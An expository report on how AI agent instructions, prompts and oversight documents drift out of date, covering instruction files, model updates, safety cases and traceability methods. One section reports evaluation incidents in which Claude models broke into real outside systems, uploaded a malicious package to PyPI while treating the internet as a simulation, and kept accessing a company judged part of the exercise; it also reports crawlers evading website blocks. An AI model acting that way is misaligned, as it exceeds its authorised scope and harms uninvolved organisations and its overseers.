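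The coding standard in Mohammadi and colleagues' first trials is a similar case. It required good practice, such as storing money in whole cents, while the existing code divided amounts as floating-point numbers. The agents followed the standard and wrote better code than the existing code. If they had been given Xu and Wu's sentence, they would probably have copied the floating-point division.

Following the code over the instructions could be expensive when the instruction limits what the software may do. Suppose the refund shop uses a coding agent to maintain its software, and the instruction file contains the line "No refund may exceed 50 euros per order." A developer mistypes the constant in the code as 500. If the agent then copies the existing code when it adds a new way of paying refunds, customers can get 500 euros there too. The code shows only what the software currently does,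 so the agent can't rely on it to learn what the software must not do.

A personal instruction file also makes the outcome depend on who runs the agent. If one developer has added the sentence and a colleague has not, the first developer's agent may extend the old design while the colleague's agent replaces it. A rule built into the product would avoid this inconsistency, but it would also apply to teams that are in the middle of a migration and never chose the rule.

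The second half of the sentence, which tells the agent to report disagreements, has none of these drawbacks. Codex CLI reported the conflict in two of 80 runs without the sentence and in all 80 with it. Anyone who reads the reply can then correct whichever side is wrong. But a report at the end of an unattended run arrives after the agent has made its choice, and somebody has to read it before the new code is used.

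### Marking descriptions, goals and limits

Xu and Wu distinguish rules, which an agent should follow, from descriptions of the code, which it can check. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and "We use `print` for progress messages" is a description. They suggest that model makers train models to make that check. But they point out that developers often phrase descriptions as commands. "Use `print` for progress messages" might describe an old habit or set a new policy, and the wording does not show which.

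The author of the line usually does know, and could mark it. Three marks would cover the cases above:

| Mark | Example | What the agent should do if the code disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Progress messages use `print`. | Follow the code and report that the line is out of date |
| Goal | New screens do not use MUI. | Follow the line in new code, and leave old code alone unless the task is to change it |
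| Limit | No refund may exceed 50 euros per order. | Obey the line, report the conflict and ask before going further |

A short instruction at the top of the file would explain the marks. Xu and Wu's sentence would still help with outdated descriptions, without weakening the other two kinds of line. The instruction for goals would also forbid the kind of unrequested rewriting that broke the tests in 17 runs.

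Marking each line as a description, a goal or a limit would also help the people who maintain the file. When a checking program finds a mismatch, a description probably needs new wording, a goal may only need more time, and a limit needs attention the same day. Some lines would have to be split. For example, "The refund tool rejects anything above 50 euros" describes the tool and implies a limit, but if the tool changes, only the description becomes false.

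Such marks may not work perfectly, and no study has tested them. Xu and Wu's sentence worked, which shows that agents can apply one rule of precedence, but three rules are harder, and people may mark lines wrongly. A mark can also go out of date, as when a team abandons a migration but leaves the goal in the file. A finished migration causes less trouble because the code then matches the line.

An agent that follows the code needs an up-to-date view of it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) changed files just after an agent had read them and graded the agent's answer against the new contents. Without help, three models answered correctly in 15 to 24 of 40 tasks, although all three solved all 40 when nothing changed during the run. A notice that a file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. When a program tracked the changes and updated or removed the old text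 in the model's context, all three again solved all 40. An agent checking a description against the code should therefore reread the file first, especially when other people or agents are working on the project.

### A prompt that misdescribed its surroundings

A prompt can also be wrong about where the agent is working. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. In each test, the model had to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to all four prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open from the start.

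Claude Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while describing the internet as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown its tool outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but it continued at about the same rate. In replays of the incident, the uploads stopped when researchers inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, but in 22% of these replays the model still looked for a simulated way to continue.

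The prompts also did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. In replays, the model went on to access the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer prohibition in a user message reduced it to zero. This fits Xu and Wu's account that models give instructions more weight than tool output, although the user message was also more forceful. But the line that stopped the PyPI uploads came in tool output, so an unambiguous statement there can also work.

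The false description only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. A correct prompt might have prevented the attacks, but an agent that trusts one sentence in its prompt over hours of contrary evidence is dangerous whenever that sentence is wrong.

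It may also help to tell an agent that it can end a task if its environment has failed. In one replay, the researchers added this instruction to an internal research model's prompt, and the model stopped within four turns every time after its target went offline. The original prompt had not given it this option.

### The same prompt with a new model

An agent's behaviour can also change when the vendor replaces the model, even if every document stays the same. Expectations that nobody wrote down are the most exposed to this. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt *underspecified* if it omits an essential requirement, so that the model can behave in several valid but inconsistent ways. For example, a prompt for a travel adviser might ask for friendly, personal suggestions but not mention visas. If the first model reminds travellers about visas anyway, the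 developer never notices the gap, and the replacement model may leave the reminder out.

The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements and checked the answers against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather.

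These guesses could change when the model was updated. Across several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to write skimmable answers and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

The refund shop could have the same problem. Its prompt includes an instruction to pass large requests to staff, but none to tell the customer that a person will reply. If the old model told customers anyway and the new one doesn't, they will wait without knowing why. A search for outdated statements would find nothing, because no sentence in the prompt has become false.

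Writing every requirement into the prompt solves only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues found that models' accuracy in following each requirement fell by as much as 19% as the number of requirements in the prompt grew. It makes more sense to state only the important requirements that the model does not already meet reliably, and to keep tests for the rest.

Explicit instructions may also work less well after a model update. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 questions and tasks from three benchmarks on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted an item as better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. After every update, the model did better on some items and worse on others in all three benchmarks, even where the average score rose.

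On the benchmark for following exact instructions, scores fell on 13.3% of the prompts and rose on 6.7% after the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were ignored. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

The damage also depends on the wording of the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, 2.3% of previously correct judgements became wrong when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced version 3.7. With a different prompt, the rate was much higher for nearly all the model families in the study.

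Some instructions become harmful when a new model no longer has the fault they were written to correct. OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider lines such as "be concise", because the model already writes more concisely by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, which often spelled out each step because earlier models needed the help. The recorded reasons that Chakrabarti tested would help here. A developer who reads the note "added because the old model's replies were too long" would know to review the line when the model changes.

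Some model updates cause little trouble. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model works well with prompts written for Claude Opus 4.8, though it also lists behaviour that often needs adjustment. When an update does cause problems, teams can fix them. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report that successive GPT upgrades made their company's business search product inconsistent, and that redesigned prompts and a set of tests fully restored its reliability.

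Such a repair is easiest when the team knows the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a vendor can alter a hosted model without changing its version or address, and proposes that businesses test each update before they adopt it. They can do this only if the vendor lets them stay on the old version while they test.

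## Does oversight paperwork match the system it describes?

Managers, auditors and regulators seldom read an agent's code. They approve the agent based on risk assessments, system cards and technical documentation. This paperwork can mislead them if a document they need is missing, was false from the start or is out of date. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and railway equipment have had to produce such documents for much longer than makers of agents, so their record is the best guide to what can go wrong.

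### Links that the guidelines require

Many guidelines for safety-critical software require developers to record trace links, as evidence that they followed a rigorous process and that the system is safe to use. In 2014, a group of researchers tested whether projects comply:

1. They parsed a guideline to extract the types of item it covers, such as requirements, code and tests, and the links it prescribes between them. The result was a model of which types must connect to which.
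2. They compared this model with the links that a project had recorded.
3. They listed the places where the two differed, including missing paths, redundant records and inconsistent ones.

Suppose a guideline for the refund shop required every safeguard in a risk assessment to link to the rule or tool that provides it, and from there to a test. The model would be safeguard → rule or tool → test. Statement A3, that the refund tool rejects anything above 50 euros, has a complete path because it links to `issue_refund`, and the developer has a test that requests 51 euros. Statement A4, that staff decide larger refunds, links to rule R4 and `hand_to_staff`, but its path is incomplete if nobody has written a test for the handover. An inconsistent record might link A2 to a deleted rule. A redundant one might repeat a link in two tables, so that a person who updates one table leaves the other wrong.

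The researchers examined seven safety-critical systems, and none fully conformed to its guideline. The seven probably weren't a random sample. Even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 65%, because at that rate all seven would fail about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Full conformance is also a strict standard, since a project with thousands of correct links fails if a single link is missing.

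When a link is missing, a certifier cannot follow the argument from a hazard to the code that controls it, but the system may still be safe and the statements about it may still be true. Statements can also be wrong when every link in the matrix is in place, as six were on the afternoon the shop's developer raised the refund limit.

### The Nimrod safety case

In several industries, the central oversight document is a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling.

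The makers of RAF Nimrod XV230 and the Ministry of Defence finished its safety case only the year before the aircraft was lost. The British government published the findings of an independent inquiry as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, which a training company reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

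The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which later destroyed the aircraft, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's project team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

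This safety case was false from the start. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, the last of them 12 years before work on the safety case began. A system for tracking later changes to the aircraft would therefore not have exposed the error. According to the inquiry, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

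The evidence against the safety case was in its own supporting reports. A program that checked only whether the case linked to a list of hazards would have approved it. To find the open hazards, it would also have had to check the status of each one. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, repeats the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that a diagram may include the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward.

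Some faults could not have been found in the paperwork. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppressant system, and the safety case did not address this. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have pointed this out, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role in writing and updating such documents. Likewise, anyone in customer service at the refund shop would know that the weekly refund checks never began.

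Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. He passed on advice from two University of York researchers that the document should argue that the risks are controlled and indicate where more work is needed. In a document about an AI agent, the claim "The agent cannot pay an improper refund" would become "The agent can pay improper refunds of up to 50 euros per order, and nobody yet checks for them."

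The Nimrod case shows how badly an approved document can misdescribe a system, but not how often this happens, because the inquiry examined the document only after a disaster. Haddon-Cave found a dozen common shortcomings in military safety cases, including audits that tended to check the process rather than the substance, and finished safety cases that "languish on shelves". He still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

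### Updating safety evidence after a change

A safety case that is correct at first can become outdated. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues ran the largest survey of how engineers prevent this, *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016). They questioned 97 practitioners in 28 countries, most often from aerospace, about *change impact analysis*, which means finding out which other items a change affects.

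Of the 73 respondents who answered the question about safety cases, 28.8% said changes had never affected these documents or had done so in only a few projects. The researchers found this worrying because a safety case typically refers to hundreds of other documents that change constantly. But the share was almost the same for safety analyses (27.4%) and design specifications (26.3%), so the figure alone does not show that safety cases are unusual.

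A comparison across the answers better supports their concern. If changes to requirements or code regularly led to changes in the safety case, practitioners who often analysed the first kind of change should also have reported frequent effects on the safety case. The researchers found no strong correlation between the two. They suggest that teams may fail to carry changes through to the safety case. There could also be a harmless explanation, such as teams writing the safety case last, when the other documents have settled, or the changes not mattering to its argument. Writing it last has its own risk, though, because teams may look only for evidence that the finished system is safe.

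Practitioners do much of this work by hand:

| What changed | Respondents who trace the effects entirely by hand |
|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% |
| Requirements | 40.0% |
| Safety case | 56.1% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% |

"By hand" means reading documents and asking colleagues. The last row matters most for agents, because a risk assessment depends on assumptions about where and how the agent will work. De la Vara and colleagues point out that poor handling of changed assumptions led to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. An agent that the shop approved for its own customers might later serve another company's customers too, without any change to its code.

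Engineers also analyse the effects of changes less often after a system has entered service. 20% of respondents had done this analysis in few or no projects during development, compared with 54% during maintenance. Some of the 54% may work only on new systems. But if the difference reflects how companies behave, oversight documents get the least attention when an agent's prompts, tools and model keep changing.

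The survey doesn't show how many safety documents were stale. Respondents answered from memory, and they reported how often changes affected a document, not whether anyone then corrected it. They had all worked on this kind of analysis, so the survey left out companies that never do it.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose the shop reviews its risk assessment once a year and corrects everything in it. In between, it makes *c* changes a year at random times, each of which makes some statement in the assessment false. The chance that the assessment is still fully correct *t* years after a review is e^(−*ct*), and the average over the whole year is

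(1 − e^(−*c*)) ÷ *c*

The assessment is fully correct 63% of the time with one such change a year, 25% with four, and 8% with twelve. A yearly review may suit an aircraft that changes slowly, but it would leave the assessment of a frequently updated agent wrong for most of the year.

### Agents without documents of their own

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, has the most thorough count of oversight documents for AI agents. They looked for 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 widely used, general-purpose agents available by the end of 2025.

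Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index (2025) had a system card that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. According to the index's website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

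Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, such as protective measures, risk evaluations and known incidents. The agents that businesses use to automate their own work had the most gaps:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

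A shop that wanted a refund agent would probably use an enterprise product. According to Staufer and colleagues, makers of these products generally offer optional safeguards and publish little about built-in ones. Whoever writes the shop's risk assessment would therefore have to ask the supplier what the product does, or test it.

Many developers publish a system card for the underlying model instead of one for the agent. Staufer criticises this in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, arguing that safety also depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. A model's card can be accurate and still mislead someone approving an agent. For example, a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs to know how often it pays them, but the model's card might report only how often the model gives bad advice about them.

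The Index counts a document as missing if it isn't public, so some of these documents may exist privately. For example, a supplier may show a safety report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four of the agents.

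The Index has small inconsistencies of its own. One passage lists four agents with their own system cards, while another describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. The number of fields without information is 198 in the university's announcement and 227 in the paper. At least two people had reviewed every entry, so even careful authors evidently have trouble keeping one set of facts consistent across a paper and a press release.

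### Checking a published practice against conduct

Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the agents behaved as their documents described. The newer AI Safety Index for summer 2026 did not test this either. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on public materials and the companies' survey answers, and did not audit the systems in use. A company that published a detailed but false document could score well on both indexes.

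The *2025 AI Agent Index* describes one case in which outsiders compared a company's published practice with what its software did. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, publishes the names its software uses when it visits websites, so that site owners can recognise it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names and evaded blocks. Separately, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant that fetches a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow the restrictions that websites set for crawlers.

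The published names may all have been correct. Cloudflare alleged an omission, like the undeclared effects that Shi and colleagues found in tools. Comparing documents could not have revealed either fault. Cloudflare had to examine web traffic, and Shi and colleagues had to examine code.

An undated observation like Cloudflare's also doesn't show whether Perplexity omitted the crawlers from its list of names from the beginning or introduced them later without updating the list. Requiring a new entry for every new crawler would prevent only the second mistake.

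### Grok's published prompts

Publishing a system prompt should let outsiders check what a company tells its model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began doing this in 2025 after somebody tampered with the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its policies in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

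Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could review "every prompt change". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms that the prompts appeared there.

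Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public prompt to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported on 10 July in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The new line was an obvious possible cause at the time, and readers could identify it only because xAI had published the prompt.

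xAI soon gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the behaviour to a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update had unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI had withdrawn from use. They remained live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

xAI removed parts of the text and tested the results to find out which instructions were responsible. The developer Willison (2025) quoted the company's list of the lines it blamed. The list included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and instructions to match the tone of the post and to reply "just like a human". It did not include the line that Czopek had quoted from the public prompt, though the statement about offending people has a similar meaning.

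Musk also blamed the underlying model. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but the model had too much "garbage" in it. The two explanations are compatible, since a bad instruction may do more harm in one model than in another. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

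The public file could answer only some of the questions that these events raised:

| Question | Could someone answer it from the public file? |
|---|---|
| What prompt does xAI say it uses? | Yes |
| When did a line appear in the published text? | Yes, if the file's history is complete |
| Did Grok on X receive exactly this text? | No |
| Did other code add further instructions? | No |
| Which line caused a particular answer? | No, this takes experiments with the running system |

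If the deprecated instructions were missing from the public file on 7 July, the file was wrong for 16 hours, and nobody outside xAI could have known. If the file included them, readers would have had no reason to think Grok had only just started receiving them.

The incidents also show how a review process can miss changes. In May, somebody bypassed the process. In July, an update elsewhere in the code changed the prompt, and a reviewer who looks only at edits to the prompt file would miss such a change. xAI has not been shown to review prompts this narrowly, but any company that assembles a prompt from several sources runs this risk. It is safer to record and review the complete text that reaches the model.

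Outsiders can sometimes obtain that text. Paixão and colleagues were able to intercept what coding agents sent to their models because those agents run on the user's computer. Grok's replies on X come from xAI's servers, where nobody else can intercept the request. Leaks, such as the Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot confirm that they are genuine and complete.

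A cryptographic signature would only partly help. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests to websites, so a site can verify where a request came from. A chatbot company could also sign a record of the prompt behind each reply. The company could not then deny having issued the record, but outsiders would still have to trust that the record matched the prompt the server had used. Someone with access to the server, such as an independent auditor, would have to check that.

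Neither incident is a clear case of a stale document. In May, xAI's rule that prompt changes needed review presumably stated its policy correctly, but someone broke it. In July, the outdated text was a set of instructions that xAI had withdrawn, and it caused harm because the system started using it again.

### Which of the three failures has anyone counted?

The only rate that has been measured is how often public documents are missing. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 26 (87%) had no published system card of their own. The figure describes large, general-purpose products at the end of 2025. It doesn't cover the many more agents that companies build for themselves, whose risk assessments outsiders never see.

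The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a document that was false from the start can pass several rounds of approval, but it does not show how often this happens. It supports prediction 4, that some rules would be false from the start, though it is a different kind of document. It also fits prediction 6, that reporting a mismatch does not by itself lead to a repair. BAE Systems' own reports marked the fatal hazard as open, and the people who received them either did not read them or rated the hazard as tolerable.

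The survey of safety engineers describes much manual work and less analysis once a system is in service. These conditions make stale documents likely, but the survey doesn't establish how many there are. Prediction 3 was that risk assessments, being further from the code, would be less accurate than instruction files. It remains untested because neither the survey nor the Index measures the share of false statements in a risk assessment.

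Researchers could measure both rates by adapting methods from earlier studies. They would need dated versions of an agent's system card or risk assessment, and the code, prompts and tool lists from the same dates. For each statement, they would check whether it was true when it was written and still true after each release. Bharti separated the two kinds of error this way for verdicts on MCP servers. The same work on risk assessments would take longer, because a program can compare two texts, but somebody has to visit the shop to find out whether its staff check the refunds.

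## Which methods find missing links and keep existing ones current?

Few teams have time to reread every document after every change. Trace links let them reread only the statements connected to what changed. But somebody has to find the links first, and links can go out of date.

### What good links are worth

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Mäder and Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects that others had developed. The participants had trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 1.5 times as many correct solutions.

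Mäder and Egyed gave the participants these links ready-made. *ReqToCode* (2026), a proposal for building links into the code itself, describes the links in that study as maintained and argues that stale links actively harm developers by misleading them. That is plausible, but the study compared working with links to working without them and did not test stale links.

The time saved by using links must also exceed the time spent updating them. Suppose a change takes an hour without links and 24% less, or about 46 minutes, with them. If updating the links takes five minutes after every change, they save time overall only if people use them in at least 35% of changes (5 ÷ 14.4). A team that uses its links less often than that would lose time, but might still want them to reduce mistakes.

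Rempel and Mäder (2017) found that open-source projects with more complete links had fewer defects. The links may not be the cause, because a careful team may both record its links and test its code thoroughly. The controlled experiment makes it more believable that links prevent some defects, but it can't show how much of the difference in defects between these projects was due to links.

### From shared words to language models

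*Link recovery* means finding missing links by comparing the content of documents and code. A long-established method, which Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc (2018) describe in *Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification*, ranks texts by the words they share:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each text.
2. Multiply each count by ln(*N* ÷ *n*), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. Rare words then count for more, and a word that occurs in every text counts for nothing.
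3. Compare two texts, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity: Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²). The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no weighted words.
4. Suggest the pairs with the highest scores.

For the refund agent, the keywords might be "refund, money, order, euros" for `issue_refund`, "order, delivery, status" for `look_up_order`, and "conversation, staff" for `hand_to_staff`. "Order" occurs in two of the three texts, so its weight is ln(3 ÷ 2) = 0.41. The other words each occur in one text, so their weight is ln 3 = 1.10. Rule R3, with the keywords "refund, euros, order", scores 0.83 with `issue_refund`, 0.06 with `look_up_order` and 0 with `hand_to_staff`.

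The ranking is right for R3 but not for R5, "Do not promise delivery dates". R5 shares the word "delivery" with `look_up_order`, so the method would suggest a link, even though following that rule doesn't involve a tool. It would also miss links for a rule about "reimbursing" customers, because that word doesn't appear in any of the tools.

Newer methods depend less on exact words. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program called LiSSA uses embeddings to retrieve the 20 code files most similar to a requirement, then uses a second model to classify each file as linked to the requirement or not.

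In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) skipped retrieval and gave GPT-5 all the code at once. In another version, one agent argued for links, a second argued against them, and a third decided. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) tested several older methods on two of the same programs, eTour (tourism) and iTrust (health care). The first three rows below come from Hey and Frattini, and the rest from Banerjee and colleagues.

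| Method | eTour precision | eTour recall | iTrust precision | iTrust recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 56% | 43% | 21% | 23% |
| 20 most similar files, all accepted | 22% | 82% | 6% | 53% |
| 20 most similar files, judged by GPT-4o | 41% | 73% | 20% | 45% |
| 20 most similar files, judged by GPT-5 | 54% | 55% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-5 reads all the code | 56% | 61% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-5 reads all the code and includes doubtful links | 24% | 87% | 12% | 86% |
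| GPT-5 agents debate, including doubtful links | 32% | 83% | 15% | 79% |

The first row overstates how well the oldest method performs, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose its cut-off score. Even so, it was as precise as GPT-5 on eTour. Language models most clearly improve recall, once they can read everything. When a program retrieves only 20 files per requirement, the model that judges them cannot find links to files the program left out. On iTrust, the retrieval step alone missed 134 of the 286 true links.

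The debate cut the number of suggestions by about 30% on these two programs and lost few true links. On Dronology, a program for controlling drones, it halved the suggestions, from 1,499 to 752, but recall fell from 70% to 50%.

All three programs are small (eTour and iTrust have 12,000 to 15,000 lines) and written in Java. A company with millions of lines of code could not fit them all into one prompt. The three programs are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. But newer models may do better than this version of GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

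### What the percentages mean for a reviewer

Suppose a team wants to link 40 prompt rules to 50 code files. There are 2,000 candidate pairs, of which 80 are true links. A method with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 gives this result:

- It finds 0.8 × 80 = 64 true links.
- It suggests 64 ÷ 0.5 = 128 links in total, so 64 are false alarms.
- It misses 80 − 64 = 16 true links.

A reviewer now reads 128 pairs instead of 2,000. But to find the other 16 links, he would have to read the remaining 1,872 pairs, of which fewer than 1% are true links. Few people would do this, so a missed link probably stays missing, whereas a reviewer can reject a false alarm in a moment. Researchers therefore tend to value recall above precision.

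The method in this example is better than most. At the debate's average rates across the three programs (24.5% precision and 71.0% recall), the reviewer would get about 57 true links and 175 false alarms, with 23 links missing. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of about 60% to 70% for another method based on language models and concludes that people still need to check the results.

### Texts that are easy or hard to link

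How well a method finds missing links depends heavily on how people write the requirements and code. One eTour requirement describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site, and six files help implement it. When Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the code and a strict prompt, it found four of the six. One of the files it missed contains no reference to feedback, visits or comments, and only 30 of the 281 lines in the other concern visits.

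Hey and Frattini found that link recovery was less accurate for requirements with long steps, negations, or pronouns referring to earlier text, and slightly more accurate for requirements that mentioned implementation details. Prompts often contain negations, such as "Never refund more than 50 euros" and "Do not promise delivery dates", so their rules may be harder to link than ordinary requirements.

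Naming the relevant code in the text helps most. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) tested models on documentation from two projects. Between 87% and 100% of the links they suggested were correct, and the published scores imply that they found roughly 47% to 75% of the true links. In the project with narrative documentation, which more closely resembles an instruction file, links were easiest to find when the text named the piece of code. The shop could therefore write "Never use `issue_refund` to pay more than 50 euros on one order." If a developer later renamed the tool, a simple search would reveal the outdated name.

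Drift can also mislead a language model. eTour's comments were translated from Italian into English, sometimes badly, and one gave the result for an unsuccessful search as the result for a successful one. Such an error barely affects a method that counts shared words, but Banerjee and colleagues warn that it can bias a model that uses comments to work out what code does. Language models may therefore be least reliable at recovering links in projects whose documentation is already out of date, which are the projects that most need link recovery.

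Some tools look for links to decisions instead of code. *Establishing Traceability Links between Release Notes & Software Artifacts* (2025) tested models on matching entries in release notes with the changes behind them. The best model's first suggestion was the right pull request 73% of the time and the right issue 70% of the time. It did better when it was also given how close together the dates were. The same approach might suggest why somebody changed a prompt when nobody recorded the reason.

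### Keeping links up to date

*Link maintenance* means updating links when the items they connect change. If a developer renamed `issue_refund`, split it into two tools or deleted it, the link from R3 would lead to the wrong place or nowhere.

One approach is to have a program watch the linked items and, when one changes, alert the owners of the items linked to it. *UOOR* (2025) describes a tool that monitors requirements documents and shows developers the new version of a changed requirement so they can adjust the linked code. The refund shop would need alerts in the opposite direction. If `MAX_REFUND_PER_ORDER` had been linked to all six statements that depend on it, raising the limit would have alerted everyone responsible for them.

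Alerts would be useless if there were too many of them. If the shop linked the six statements to the whole file instead of to the one line, and developers edited that file 20 times a month, the edits would trigger 120 alerts a month. Nearly all would be irrelevant, and people would soon ignore them.

Rules can also update existing links. According to *ReqToCode*, Mäder and Gotel developed methods that recognise particular changes to a design and adjust the links to match. For example, if a developer splits a tool in two, a rule might copy its links to both halves so that a person can delete the wrong ones. The methods still depend on continuous monitoring and human checks.

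Trace Link Evolver, a program from 2018, does something similar for links between requirements and code. It compares each version of the code with the next in three ways:

1. Tools that detect restructuring look for changes such as a renamed or divided class, which is a group of related functions.
2. Word similarity shows how closely the changed code matches each requirement.
3. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, combine these clues to identify which of several predefined kinds of change has occurred, and the program updates the links to match.

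Its developers first tested it in a controlled experiment on revisions of two Java programs. They then compared several variants, some with corrections from human analysts, over six releases of Dronology. Finally, they ran it over 27 releases of the Cassandra database, where the updated links were significantly more accurate than links generated from word similarity alone.

This result supports updating old links rather than starting afresh, but it dates from before language models could read a whole program at once. Errors can also accumulate over many releases. If each update preserved 99% of the correct links, only 76% would remain after 27 updates (0.99²⁷).

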